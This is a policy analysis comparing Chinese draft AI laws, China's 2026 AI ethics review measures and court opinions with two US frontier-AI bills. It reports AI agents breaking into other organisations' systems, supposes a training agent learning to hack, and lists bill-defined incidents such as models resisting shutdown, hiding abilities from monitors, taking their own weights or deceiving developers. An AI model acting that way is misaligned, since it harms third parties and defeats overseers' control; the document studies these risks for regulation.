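The real case also shows that a short deadline is not enough. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to connect it to its own agents. A company in that position would miss a four-hour deadline that ran from the attack, because it would not yet know there was anything to report. But if the deadline ran from discovery, a company could put off reporting indefinitely by never checking its logs. The usual solution is to start the clock at discovery and also require companies to look for problems.

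After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, Phoenix reports. Neither Chinese draft expressly requires such a review. The Scholars' Draft comes closer because it requires companies to keep logs of their development work, which a regulator investigating one incident could ask to see.

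If the Hangzhou company's agents had attacked an American platform, the Chinese and US governments would also have needed to talk. In September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. An opinion article in Zaobao, *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* (2026), argues that frontier companies in both countries aren't supplying the information the channel needs. In this example, the Chinese government might first have heard about the attack from the US government.

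## Ethics review

An ethics review considers whether a research or development project should go ahead at all, whereas a risk assessment looks for what could go wrong with a product and how to prevent it. Suppose a company wants to build a companion chatbot that lonely people will talk to for hours every day. A risk assessment might find that the chatbot leaks private conversations or gives dangerous advice, and recommend fixes. An ethics committee could accept all the fixes and still refuse the project because it thinks making people dependent on a chatbot does them more harm than good.

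Under the Scholars' Draft, a company can assess its own product shortly before launch, and nobody has to approve the result. By contrast, an ethics committee includes lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers. It normally reviews a plan before the work begins and can approve it, send it back for changes or refuse it.

### What the expert drafts require

The Model Law came out of a research project on AI ethics review, but the main provision on the subject in version 1.0 is one sentence long. Article 40, in DigiChina's translation, requires developers and providers to carry out ethics reviews "in accordance with relevant national regulations". The article doesn't specify who must have an ethics committee, who sits on it or what it examines.

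Companies that want a permit would also need an ethics review system, and would have to send the National AI Office documents on the system and how they have put it into practice. The office would learn about a company's procedure but wouldn't necessarily see the committee's decisions, which the draft doesn't require anyone to publish. Version 3.0 probably has fuller provisions, since Zhou and colleagues write that it puts ethics review into practice throughout an AI system's life.

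The Scholars' Draft also relies on other rules to require ethics reviews. In CSET's translation, Article 42 makes companies check in their risk assessments whether they have carried out any ethics review the law requires, but no article of the draft requires one. Article 58 leaves the detailed rules to a national coordination body and the oversight departments. Because providers and developers of critical AI must report on their yearly assessments, a department might learn that a review took place without learning what the committee thought.

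Article 68 would create a committee of experts in technology, law, ethics, social science and medicine to support the government's AI safety work with advice and assessments. The committee would have no power to refuse a company's project.

It is not known whether the Zhejiang Draft has provisions on ethics review. The other two drafts would leave almost everything to the official ethics rules, which are already in force and much more detailed.

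### The official rules of 2023 and 2026

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments published trial measures on AI ethics review on 3 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The Chinese text is dated 20 March and took effect when issued. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the measures' 37 articles and annex into English.

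These measures apply an older system to AI. In March 2022, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy on ethics in science and technology, according to Geopolitechs. Ten bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, issued general measures on ethics review in September 2023. The general measures cover research on animals and on people, including research that uses people's personal data. They also cover other projects that could endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

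*《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin, 2024) identifies a list of higher-risk activities and a second review by experts as two new ideas in the 2023 measures. The AI measures keep both, add criteria written for AI, and require committees to include experts in AI technology and its applications. The 2023 measures still apply where the AI measures have no rule.

Both sets of measures cover research as well as products, so the AI measures can apply to a model that is never released. The rules on public generative AI services don't cover such a model. The research exemption in the Scholars' Draft wouldn't necessarily exempt it from the AI measures, because the exemption only limits the scope of that draft.

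### Who must set up or hire a committee

The AI measures apply to research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A project to make a model run on cheaper chips might pose none of these risks and so need no review.

Article 9 requires ethics committees in line with Article 4 of the 2023 measures. Article 4 applies to organisations in fields such as AI, medicine and the life sciences if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. Others may set up a committee if they need one. This is narrower than Geopolitechs' commentary, which describes committees as compulsory for every university, research institution and company that develops AI. A frontier developer would find it hard to argue that none of its work is sensitive, but a small firm that makes invoice-sorting software might be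 able to.

An organisation must hire a service centre for any project that needs review if it has no committee or its committee isn't capable of doing the review. Researchers who don't belong to an organisation must do the same. Local authorities and ministries can set up these centres within existing institutions. The centres must have qualified full-time staff and can also offer training and advice. China Electronics News presents support for small firms as a way to lower their compliance costs, though the measures don't set the centres' fees.

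The service centres are still at an early stage. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in provinces with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The programme is meant to establish how reviews and services should operate in practice.

### From application to decision

The ordinary procedure has five steps:

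1. The project leader applies to the committee or service centre. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, tests, funding, planned products and expected users. It also includes an assessment of ethical risks, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the ethical rules.
2. The committee decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. If papers are missing, it must list all of them at once.
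3. At least five members meet, including experts in AI technology, applications, ethics and law. They can invite outside advisers who have no direct interest in the project, but the advisers can't vote.
4. Within 30 days of accepting the application, the committee approves the project, asks for a revised plan or refuses. It can take longer over complicated cases.
5. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are good enough, the committee must decide again within seven working days.

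Geopolitechs translates one possible outcome as "approval after modification". Under the Chinese wording, the committee reviews the project again after the changes, so a developer can't start work just by promising to make them.

The committee has to consider six subjects: human well-being, fairness, control and reliability, transparency, traceable responsibility, and privacy. On human well-being, it asks whether the project has scientific and social value and whether the benefits justify the risks. On control and reliability, it asks whether the system can cope with extreme situations and whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation. The measures don't set a pass mark for any of the six or require any particular test of a model's abilities.

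After a project is approved, its leader must promptly report changes in ethical risk, and the committee must check on the project again, usually at least once a year. The committee can suspend or end the work if necessary.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most projects | At least five committee members | 30 days, can be extended |
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-up checks where little has changed | At least two members | 30 days, can be extended |
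| Second review | Activities on an official list | Government-appointed experts, after the first review | Another 30 days |
| Emergency | Public emergencies and other urgent situations | Committee or service centre | Usually 72 hours; 36 hours for the stage before a second review |

Two members can approve a project through simplified review, but if they disagree, have doubts or reach a negative opinion, the project goes to an ordinary review.

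### The second review by outside experts

Three kinds of development work need a second review:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or personal health.

The organisation applies for the second review after its own committee or service centre has approved the project. Companies owned by the central government and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the relevant ministry, and all other organisations apply to the provincial authority. The ministry or authority appoints a panel, which checks whether the first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable. The original committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. Follow-up checks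 normally take place at least every six months, and the project must go through both reviews again if there is a major change in risk.

Under a large exception in Article 26, an organisation may skip the second review if its work already requires registration, filing or approval under the rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and if those procedures check compliance with ethical requirements. This spares companies duplicate reviews, a common complaint, but the procedures may happen at a different time from the review they replace. For public generative AI services they come before launch, when training may have finished months earlier. Officials can still stop the release at that point, but it is too late for them to decide whether the company should have built the model.

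Organisations must register their committees and any listed activities on a national platform. They must also submit an annual report on the committee's work and progress reports on listed projects. The science ministry shares the registration data with other departments. The 2023 measures require reviewers to make their system and procedures public, but the AI measures don't require anyone to publish decisions on individual projects. An outsider might find out how a developer's committee works without learning that it had approved a dangerous project.

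### Changes between the draft and the final text

The industry ministry published the draft for comment on 7 August 2025. The time limits, the basic procedure and the three listed activities stayed almost the same in the final version, but several other details changed.

The most important change for frontier developers is that the final text no longer explicitly requires applicants to assess misuse. According to CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), the draft would have required them to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final text refers only to the technology's expected application. A company building a model for biology research could therefore argue that it needn't assess whether terrorists might use the model. A committee could still ask about this, but the draft would have required the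 company to address it without being asked. The final text does add monitoring and early warning to the plans that applicants must submit.

The draft required organisations with "the necessary prerequisites" to have an ethics committee, so a company might have avoided the duty by claiming it lacked staff or money. The final text instead bases the duty on the sensitivity of the research, which is a better test because a poorly resourced laboratory can also do dangerous work.

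The draft let authorities hand second reviews to service centres. The final text keeps this but forbids a centre to do both reviews of the same project, which prevents it from checking its own opinion. The final text also makes privacy a separate subject for review and moves human well-being to the top of the list. For penalties, the draft named only the science and technology progress law, while the final text adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

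The draft would have required developers to keep records good enough to identify the exact stage where a problem arose and the person responsible. The final text drops this requirement, one of the draft's more practical ones, but still requires clear logs and traceability at every stage.

### A laboratory training an autonomous agent

Suppose a private laboratory in Shenzhen plans to train an agent that repairs hospital computer networks, changing settings and restarting machines without human approval.

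A mistake could cut doctors off from patient records, so the project clearly falls within the measures. The project leader applies to the laboratory's committee before training starts. The committee can examine the data, the planned tests and the emergency plan, but not the agent's behaviour, because the agent doesn't exist yet. Under the measures, the committee must consider whether users can intervene, so it might ask for a revised plan in which hospital staff approve every restart.

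The agent is a highly autonomous system for a setting with health risks, so the laboratory needs a second review. The laboratory applies to Guangdong's provincial authority, which has 30 days to return the panel's opinion. If both reviews take the full time, the laboratory will wait about two months, plus any time it spends on revisions.

If the agent learns during training to break into computers while looking for faults, the project leader must report this promptly, and the committee can stop the work. If the change in risk is major, the project must go through both reviews again. But if the leader doesn't notice or report the behavior, the next scheduled check could be almost six months away, and the laboratory might have finished training by then.

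The result could be different if the laboratory trained a general agent able to operate almost any software. The third item on the list covers autonomous systems for risky situations, and the laboratory could argue that its agent isn't meant for any particular situation. Unless the agent could also influence public opinion, the laboratory's own committee might then be the only body that reviewed it. This would be strange, because the general agent might be able to repair hospital networks and do much else.

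### How independent an internal committee can be

A frontier model may be the most valuable project of the company that pays for the ethics committee, which puts pressure on the committee to approve it. Zhou Hui found that the governance bodies of foundation model companies lack authority and representativeness, and that their ethical standards are too abstract. Abstract standards add to this pressure, because a member who wants to refuse a project has no clear rule to cite.

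There are still good reasons to keep some of the review inside the company. Insiders know the technology, can talk to the engineers every day, and may hear about a problem long before an outside panel does. They can also suggest changes before a design becomes hard to alter.

Under the measures, a company must provide its committee with staff, offices and money, and take "effective measures" to let it work independently. The text doesn't give examples, such as protecting members from dismissal. The mix of professions should help, since a lawyer may notice something an engineer has missed, but it doesn't remove the commercial pressure. People can also report violations, which gives employees another option if the committee approves a project it should have refused.

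The AI measures don't require annual reports to include the number of refusals or the reasons for them. This information would make the reports more useful. For example, a committee that had approved 200 risky projects in a row might warrant an inspection.

The second review is the strongest safeguard because the government chooses the experts. It covers only projects on the list, and a company has to recognise that its project belongs there and apply. The experts see only projects that the first reviewers have approved, which is sensible because the main danger is that an internal committee will be too lenient.

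The outside supervisory body in Article 43 of the Model Law would probably be more independent than an ethics committee but, unlike the committee, it has no express power to stop a project.

The industry and science ministries can change the list at any time, without waiting for an AI law. Adding the training of the most capable general models would let outside experts object before training begins. The ministries would also need to limit the Article 26 exception, or developers of public chatbots could still avoid the second review.

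## Supervision, penalties and liability

No single Chinese regulator is responsible for all AI. The Cyberspace Administration leads on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and runs the register that many providers must join, as Wang and colleagues describe. The industry and science ministries oversee ethics review, and other departments supervise AI in the industries they already regulate. The Model Law would put a new agency in charge, while the Scholars' Draft would leave enforcement to the existing departments. It is not known which regulator the Zhejiang Draft would put in charge or what penalties it contains.

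### A national AI office or the existing departments

Article 51 of version 1.0 of the Model Law, in DigiChina's translation, would have the National AI Office write rules and standards, organise monitoring and audits, issue risk warnings, handle complaints and investigate violations. The office would also decide on permits, and provinces and large cities would have their own AI departments. Version 3.0 provides for "technically capable supervisory bodies", according to Zhou and colleagues, whose summary doesn't mention a national office.

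In CSET's translation of the Scholars' Draft, the national body that coordinates the departments has no power under Article 58 to inspect or punish a company.

The best argument for a single agency is that one developer's language model may be used in hospitals, banks and schools. If the model has a dangerous fault, three departments might each see a few odd incidents and miss the pattern, while a single agency would see them all. It could also employ the few people who can test a frontier model well, so that ministries don't have to compete for them. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) similarly argues that risks crossing several fields can fall into a regulatory gap when each department makes rules only for its own field.

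Existing regulators know the settings where people use AI, so a health department can judge better than a new AI office whether a diagnostic tool is safe in a busy hospital. A new office would also need time to hire staff and settle its powers. Wang and colleagues describe how regulators of self-driving cars and financial AI began with pilot projects and developed national standards from them.

The Model Law's AI office wouldn't end the overlap between regulators. The law keeps separate national security reviews, and Jason Zhou pointed out in DigiChina's forum that it doesn't explain how the negative list relates to ethics reviews. Article 12 also makes the office responsible for AI development as well as regulation, so officials whose success depends on the industry's growth may be reluctant to suspend its most important product.

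A sensible compromise, which neither draft adopts, would give one body, new or existing, responsibility for the most capable models and leave particular uses to the departments with expertise in them.

### Inspections, orders and suspensions

If a regulator suspected that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result, Article 65 of the Scholars' Draft would let officials question the people involved, copy records and inspect the premises. With evidence of illegal activity and approval from the head of the department, they could also seize equipment. They would have to keep trade secrets confidential.

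Version 1.0 of the Model Law has no comparable list of inspection powers. Its main tool is Article 54, which lets regulators summon a company for an explanation, but only after they discover a significant risk or an incident. That explanation is of little use if the company lies. Other laws might let officials search the company's offices.

Both drafts let regulators order corrections, issue warnings and confiscate illegal income. In serious cases, regulators could suspend a company's business and have its licence revoked. The National AI Office could also suspend or revoke an AI permit. Unusually, Article 16 of the Scholars' Draft allows a provincial or national department to appoint another operator to take over a data centre if significant risks arise in its operation.

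The Scholars' Draft also gives insurers a role in supervision. If the insurance contract allows it, an insurer could inspect a developer's safety measures and recommend improvements. It could raise the premium or end the contract if the developer neglected safety. But the draft only encourages developers to buy insurance, so a reckless company could avoid these inspections by not buying it.

### Fines and the duties they cover

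The fines in the two drafts are similar. A company that refuses to correct a violation could pay up to 1 million yuan, about $140,000 at the May 2024 exchange rate used in CSET's translation. The managers and staff directly responsible could each pay 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

In serious cases, the company could be fined up to 50 million yuan or a percentage of the previous year's revenue (4% in the Model Law and 5% in the Scholars' Draft). Fines for individuals rise to between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. The Scholars' Draft also allows regulators to temporarily ban these individuals from senior posts.

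Neither draft specifies whether the fixed amount or the percentage sets the limit when the two differ. For a company with revenue of 20 billion yuan, 4% would be 800 million yuan, sixteen times the fixed amount.

| Failure | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Missing risk assessment | General penalties, but none stated for skipping the security test before launch | General penalties |
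| Unreported incident | General penalties for providers | General penalties, if the incident was major or the AI critical |
| Missing ethics review | General penalties | None stated for the review itself; general penalties if the risk assessment doesn't check for it |
| Work without a required AI permit | Order to stop, and up to 4% of the previous year's revenue | General penalties, if another law requires a licence |
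| Registration obtained with false information | Loss of registration, and 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | General penalties |

The general penalties normally start with an order to correct the problem, followed by a fine if the company refuses. This works badly for hidden incidents, though it suits violations such as a missing document. A company could conceal an incident for months, report it as soon as the regulator found out, and argue that it had made the correction. It would then risk a fine mainly if the regulator considered the case "serious", a term neither draft defines. Article 62 of the Model Law allows fines in addition to or instead of an order to correct, which might let the office fine the company immediately.

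The Model Law's general penalties don't cover orders under Article 54. If a company ignores the office's order to suspend risky work but breaks no other rule, the draft specifies no fine.

Article 63, which sets the penalty for working without a permit, appears to cite the wrong article. It refers to violations of Article 32, which covers answering the public's questions, but the permit requirement is in Article 24. A court might read Article 63 as the drafters probably intended, but a company facing a large fine would raise the error. The fine is also only a percentage of revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that had sold nothing the previous year would pay nothing. Version 3.0 may have corrected these problems.

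Chinese authorities already punish some failures to assess risk. In September 2025, police found that a company supplying training data for generative models had processed face data without the required assessment of the effects on personal information. Procuratorate Daily reports that local police penalised the company and ordered it to make corrections. But the required assessment covers privacy and wouldn't have tested what a model trained on the data could do.

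### Compensation and its exceptions

Under Article 66 of the Model Law, a developer or provider that neglects its duties and causes damage must compensate those harmed unless it can prove that it wasn't at fault. The Scholars' Draft puts this burden of proof only on providers of critical AI. Other providers are liable if they cause damage and have failed to fulfil their duties under the law.

Article 89 of the Scholars' Draft adds punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. They apply in serious cases where the person or company responsible knew about a significant safety risk and didn't take the necessary measures. Both drafts would let prosecutors and consumer organisations sue on behalf of large numbers of people.

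Several rules reduce or remove punishment for companies that took precautions. Under Article 69 of the Model Law, a company whose compliance system passes an evaluation can have its violation treated as minor and escape administrative punishment. The article doesn't exclude serious violations, so a company that passed might avoid a fine even after its model caused great harm. Article 93 of the Scholars' Draft is stricter, requiring the company to have put its compliance system into practice and to cooperate with the investigation, correct the problem and accept the penalty. Both drafts extend leniency to criminal cases.

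These rules reduce state penalties but not the compensation owed to victims. For civil claims, the Scholars' Draft has a "safe harbour" for AI services that users exploit to harm others. A victim can notify the provider, which must warn the user and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account. If the provider acts too slowly, it shares liability for the additional harm. It also shares liability if it knew or should have known about the misuse and did nothing. Version 3.0 of the Model Law also has a safe harbour for generative AI, which Zhou and colleagues link to cases where it is unclear what caused the harm or who was responsible.

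Open-source developers receive more protection. Under Article 90 of the Scholars' Draft, the provider of a foundation model is jointly liable if it knows or should know that another company is using the model illegally and fails to act, unless the model is open source. IAPP's *Navigating AI's uncharted waters* describes a similar exemption in the Model Law for AI that is free and transparent. Version 1.0 contains no such rule, so the drafters probably added it later.

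The exemption in Article 90 doesn't depend on whether the developer tested its model before publishing it. A better rule would protect developers that had tested for serious dangers and disclosed what they found.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinions

The court's opinions of 7 September 2026 already affect who pays for harm. As Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, they are a judicial policy document rather than legislation or a formal judicial interpretation, but they have considerable authority over judges.

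Under Article 3, a victim normally has to prove that the company was at fault. Both expert drafts would instead require the company to disprove fault for some claims. According to Zhao, the court chose the approach in Article 3 because heavy liability could discourage innovation while the technology and industry are young.

Judges must consider what developers and providers did to prevent harm, how the AI was used, how transparent it was, how great the risks were, and whether the user could foresee and control the harm. A developer that had tested its model for a known danger and limited access to the model would therefore have a better defence than one that had done neither. But the opinions don't specify which tests or safeguards would be enough.

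Two cases described by Chang Tsi & Partners show that a company's conduct can affect its liability. In one, a provider wasn't liable because it had clearly warned users about its model's limitations. In the other, a search platform was liable for defamation after it combined false AI-generated text with a photograph that identified the victim. A warning may be a reasonable precaution against wrong answers, but it would do little to stop someone seeking a model's help with a cyberattack.

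Administrative rules can also influence a judge's view of reasonable care. Zeng Lin, a lawyer interviewed by Procuratorate Daily, said courts may refer to the Interim Measures on generative AI when assessing a company's duty of care and industry standards. A developer that ignored a required safety assessment might then face liability in court as well as penalties from the regulator.

Proving fault is hard when the company holds all the records. Under Article 17 of the opinions, if a company refuses to produce evidence without good reason, the court may accept the other side's claim about what the evidence contains. This gives companies a reason to keep good records of their tests and safeguards.

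Producers of physical products can be liable without fault, for example when a defective robot injures someone, as Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI* explains. This rule doesn't apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice through a website, because the chatbot has no physical form. The distinction is convenient for courts but is a poor guide to danger, since the same model could run both the robot and the chatbot.

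Under Article 13, judges are to give open-source developers appropriate exemptions, taking into account their licences, safety measures and disclosures. Developers that supply free code modules and publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks may avoid liability when others use the modules to cause harm. This is better than the exemption in the Scholars' Draft because it rewards disclosure. However, the article refers to "some code modules" needed to develop AI software, so a complete set of model weights may not qualify.

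Some lawyers want developers to bear more responsibility. Li Shiliang, a member of the National People's Congress, told Procuratorate Daily that curbing current abuses requires stronger accountability for those who develop and control AI. Pan Jingui of Southwest University of Political Science and Law argued that developers help shape a model's output by choosing its data, design and filters, so they can't claim to be neutral suppliers of technology.

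That argument is strongest for risks a developer could have found by testing. But even strict liability would have limits for frontier models, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and a near miss may leave nobody with damage to sue over.

### Why a developer might stay silent

A company deciding whether to report an incident will compare the likely cost of reporting it with the cost of being caught hiding it. Suppose a company with annual revenue of 2 billion yuan finds that its model has helped a user attack another firm. If it reports the incident, it expects no fine but a two-week suspension of its service, which would lose it about 77 million yuan in revenue. If it hides the incident and the regulator finds out, it expects the same suspension plus a fine of 4% of its annual revenue, or 80 million yuan.

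With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding the incident would cost about 16 million yuan on average. The company would save money by staying silent unless the chance of discovery was at least about 50%. These figures are invented and leave out lawsuits, reputation and staff honesty, but they show why reducing fines may not be enough, because the fear of suspension can matter more.

The Model Law could make companies more afraid to report incidents. A company that breaks the law and has repeated incidents can lose its permit, so each report could bring it closer to losing its main business. The Model Law offers lower fines to companies that notify the regulator, but these may not outweigh that risk. The Scholars' Draft rewards cooperation with an investigation, which may not begin until the regulator has discovered the problem.

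Civil liability can both discourage and encourage incident reporting. Under the Scholars' Draft, a report could help a victim prove that the developer knew about a danger, which is a condition for punitive damages. But a prompt report followed by effective repairs would also be evidence that the developer took reasonable measures. The Supreme People's Court's rule on withheld evidence makes silence riskier once a lawsuit begins, though a victim who never learns that AI was involved won't sue.

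Companies that report incidents honestly could be protected from fines but would still face the threat of suspension. Regulators need the power to suspend a dangerous model, but they could let the service resume as soon as tests showed that the repair worked. Companies that deliberately conceal an incident would need to face a separate fine, even if they reported it after being caught. Random inspections and whistleblower protection would make concealed incidents more likely to be discovered, so companies would have less to gain from staying silent.

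## Comparison with the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law either. On 23 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills aimed at the companies behind the most powerful models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on published safety plans, outside audits, incident reports and emergency orders. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Neither bill has legal force yet, but both are formally before a legislature, unlike any of the Chinese expert drafts.

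Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party and shows the bill in committee. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). That bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

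Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants his passed before then. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of any AI legislation as unclear. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate at a panel on 1 December all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

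### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The FRONTIER Act applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
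| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report on internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the same period | Hire a licensed outside verifier, which reports at least every six months |

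A company can work out its own tier from these figures, which it can't do with the Model Law's negative list or the Scholars' Draft's "certain level". But a laboratory that had spent $10 billion without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the thresholds, which only Congress could lower.

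The threshold would also work badly in China for now because, according to estimates ChinaTalk cited, no Chinese model released by October would have reached it.

The bill's duties centre on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

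- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Neither Chinese draft names these dangers. The FRONTIER Act omits most of the harms that the Chinese drafts cover, such as a hiring tool that discriminates or a hospital system that occasionally gives the wrong dose.

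A large developer's framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, protects model weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. This resembles the frontier safety policy that Zhang and colleagues proposed for China. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, but the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

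### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding about the risk.

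These limits define the power much more precisely than Article 54 of the Model Law, which lets the National AI Office halt risky work but sets no time limit or appeal procedure. However, courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company with a good case might lose several weeks of business before a court could hear it.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would also cover modified versions of the model. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. An unconnected person running a downloaded copy on their own computer probably wouldn't be bound, so the bill doesn't solve the problem of model weights that can't be recalled once released.

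### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost over $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These criteria could include a large software firm that builds on another company's model, but they would exclude a powerful system in its first year on sale because it would have no revenue from the year before. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions by rule every year.

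The department would require these companies to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) adds the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system. The bill itself only requires the department to consider mandating this, along with other graduated measures such as disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version. Throttling should probably be compulsory, because it would give people time to check an agent that acts very fast.

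The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and could require a backup system. These precautions help address the main objection to automatic shutdown.

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. Covered incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
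- a system that hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, such as a system that gains access to its own weights without permission.

Several of these are near misses, since nobody has to be hurt. Neither Chinese draft singles out such events.

Once the department determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to take action proportionate to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify this, for example by inspecting the company. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders.

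Lieu justifies the bill partly by citing a Commerce Department export-control directive in June that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. The government had concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. Lieu calls the directive an improvised use of a trade law and wants defined powers instead. His argument for defined powers is good, but his bill might not have helped in that case, because it would let the department order a shutdown only after an incident. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order before any harm if the risk was imminent.

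The two bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order by arguing that the order was really based on that risk.

### The bills and the Chinese drafts, duty by duty

| Duty | Chinese drafts | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
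|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before launch, with yearly checks for critical AI and permits for the negative list | Published framework and test results, with outside audits for large developers | None |
| Human intervention | Takeover of listed products (Model Law) or effective supervision of critical AI (Scholars' Draft) | Emergency orders, but no duty to build a stop function | Ability to stop, restrict and shut down |
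| Incident reporting | "Promptly" or no fixed deadline | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent danger to life | 15 days |
| Ethics review | Mostly left to official rules | None | None |
| Highest fines | 50 million yuan, or 4% to 5% of yearly revenue | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | $2 million a day; $20 million for breaches involving an emergency order |

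The biggest difference on risk assessment is whether developers must publish their assessments. Before or when it releases a model, a frontier developer would have to publish a report covering any catastrophic risk assessments made under its framework and their results. It could remove trade secrets and sensitive safety information, but would have to state what kind of material it had removed and send the full version to the Under Secretary. Under the Scholars' Draft, the developer of an ordinary system could keep its assessment private.

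The FRONTIER Act also deals directly with models that a company never releases. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Scholars' Draft could exclude the same models entirely through its research exemption.

The AI Kill Switch Act is stronger than the Chinese drafts on shutdown, but it has no rules on approval, takeover or review and doesn't expressly require companies to test the off switch. The department would have to publish standards for shutting systems down, but these would be voluntary.

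For incidents, the FRONTIER Act gives developers a much clearer duty than either Chinese draft. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

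The 72-hour period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company could delay the start by not looking for problems.

Under the Chinese drafts, a company that hid an incident might escape a fine by reporting it as soon as officials found out. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a continuing violation counts separately, with a fine of up to $1 million a day, so hiding an incident for 100 days past the deadline could cost up to $100 million. The Chinese limits could still be higher for a company with high revenue. If it earned $5 billion a year, a 4% fine would be $200 million, which daily fines under the FRONTIER Act would take at least 200 days to reach.

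The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection, unlike version 3.0 of the Model Law. The broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June included it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, which has been in committee since May 2025.

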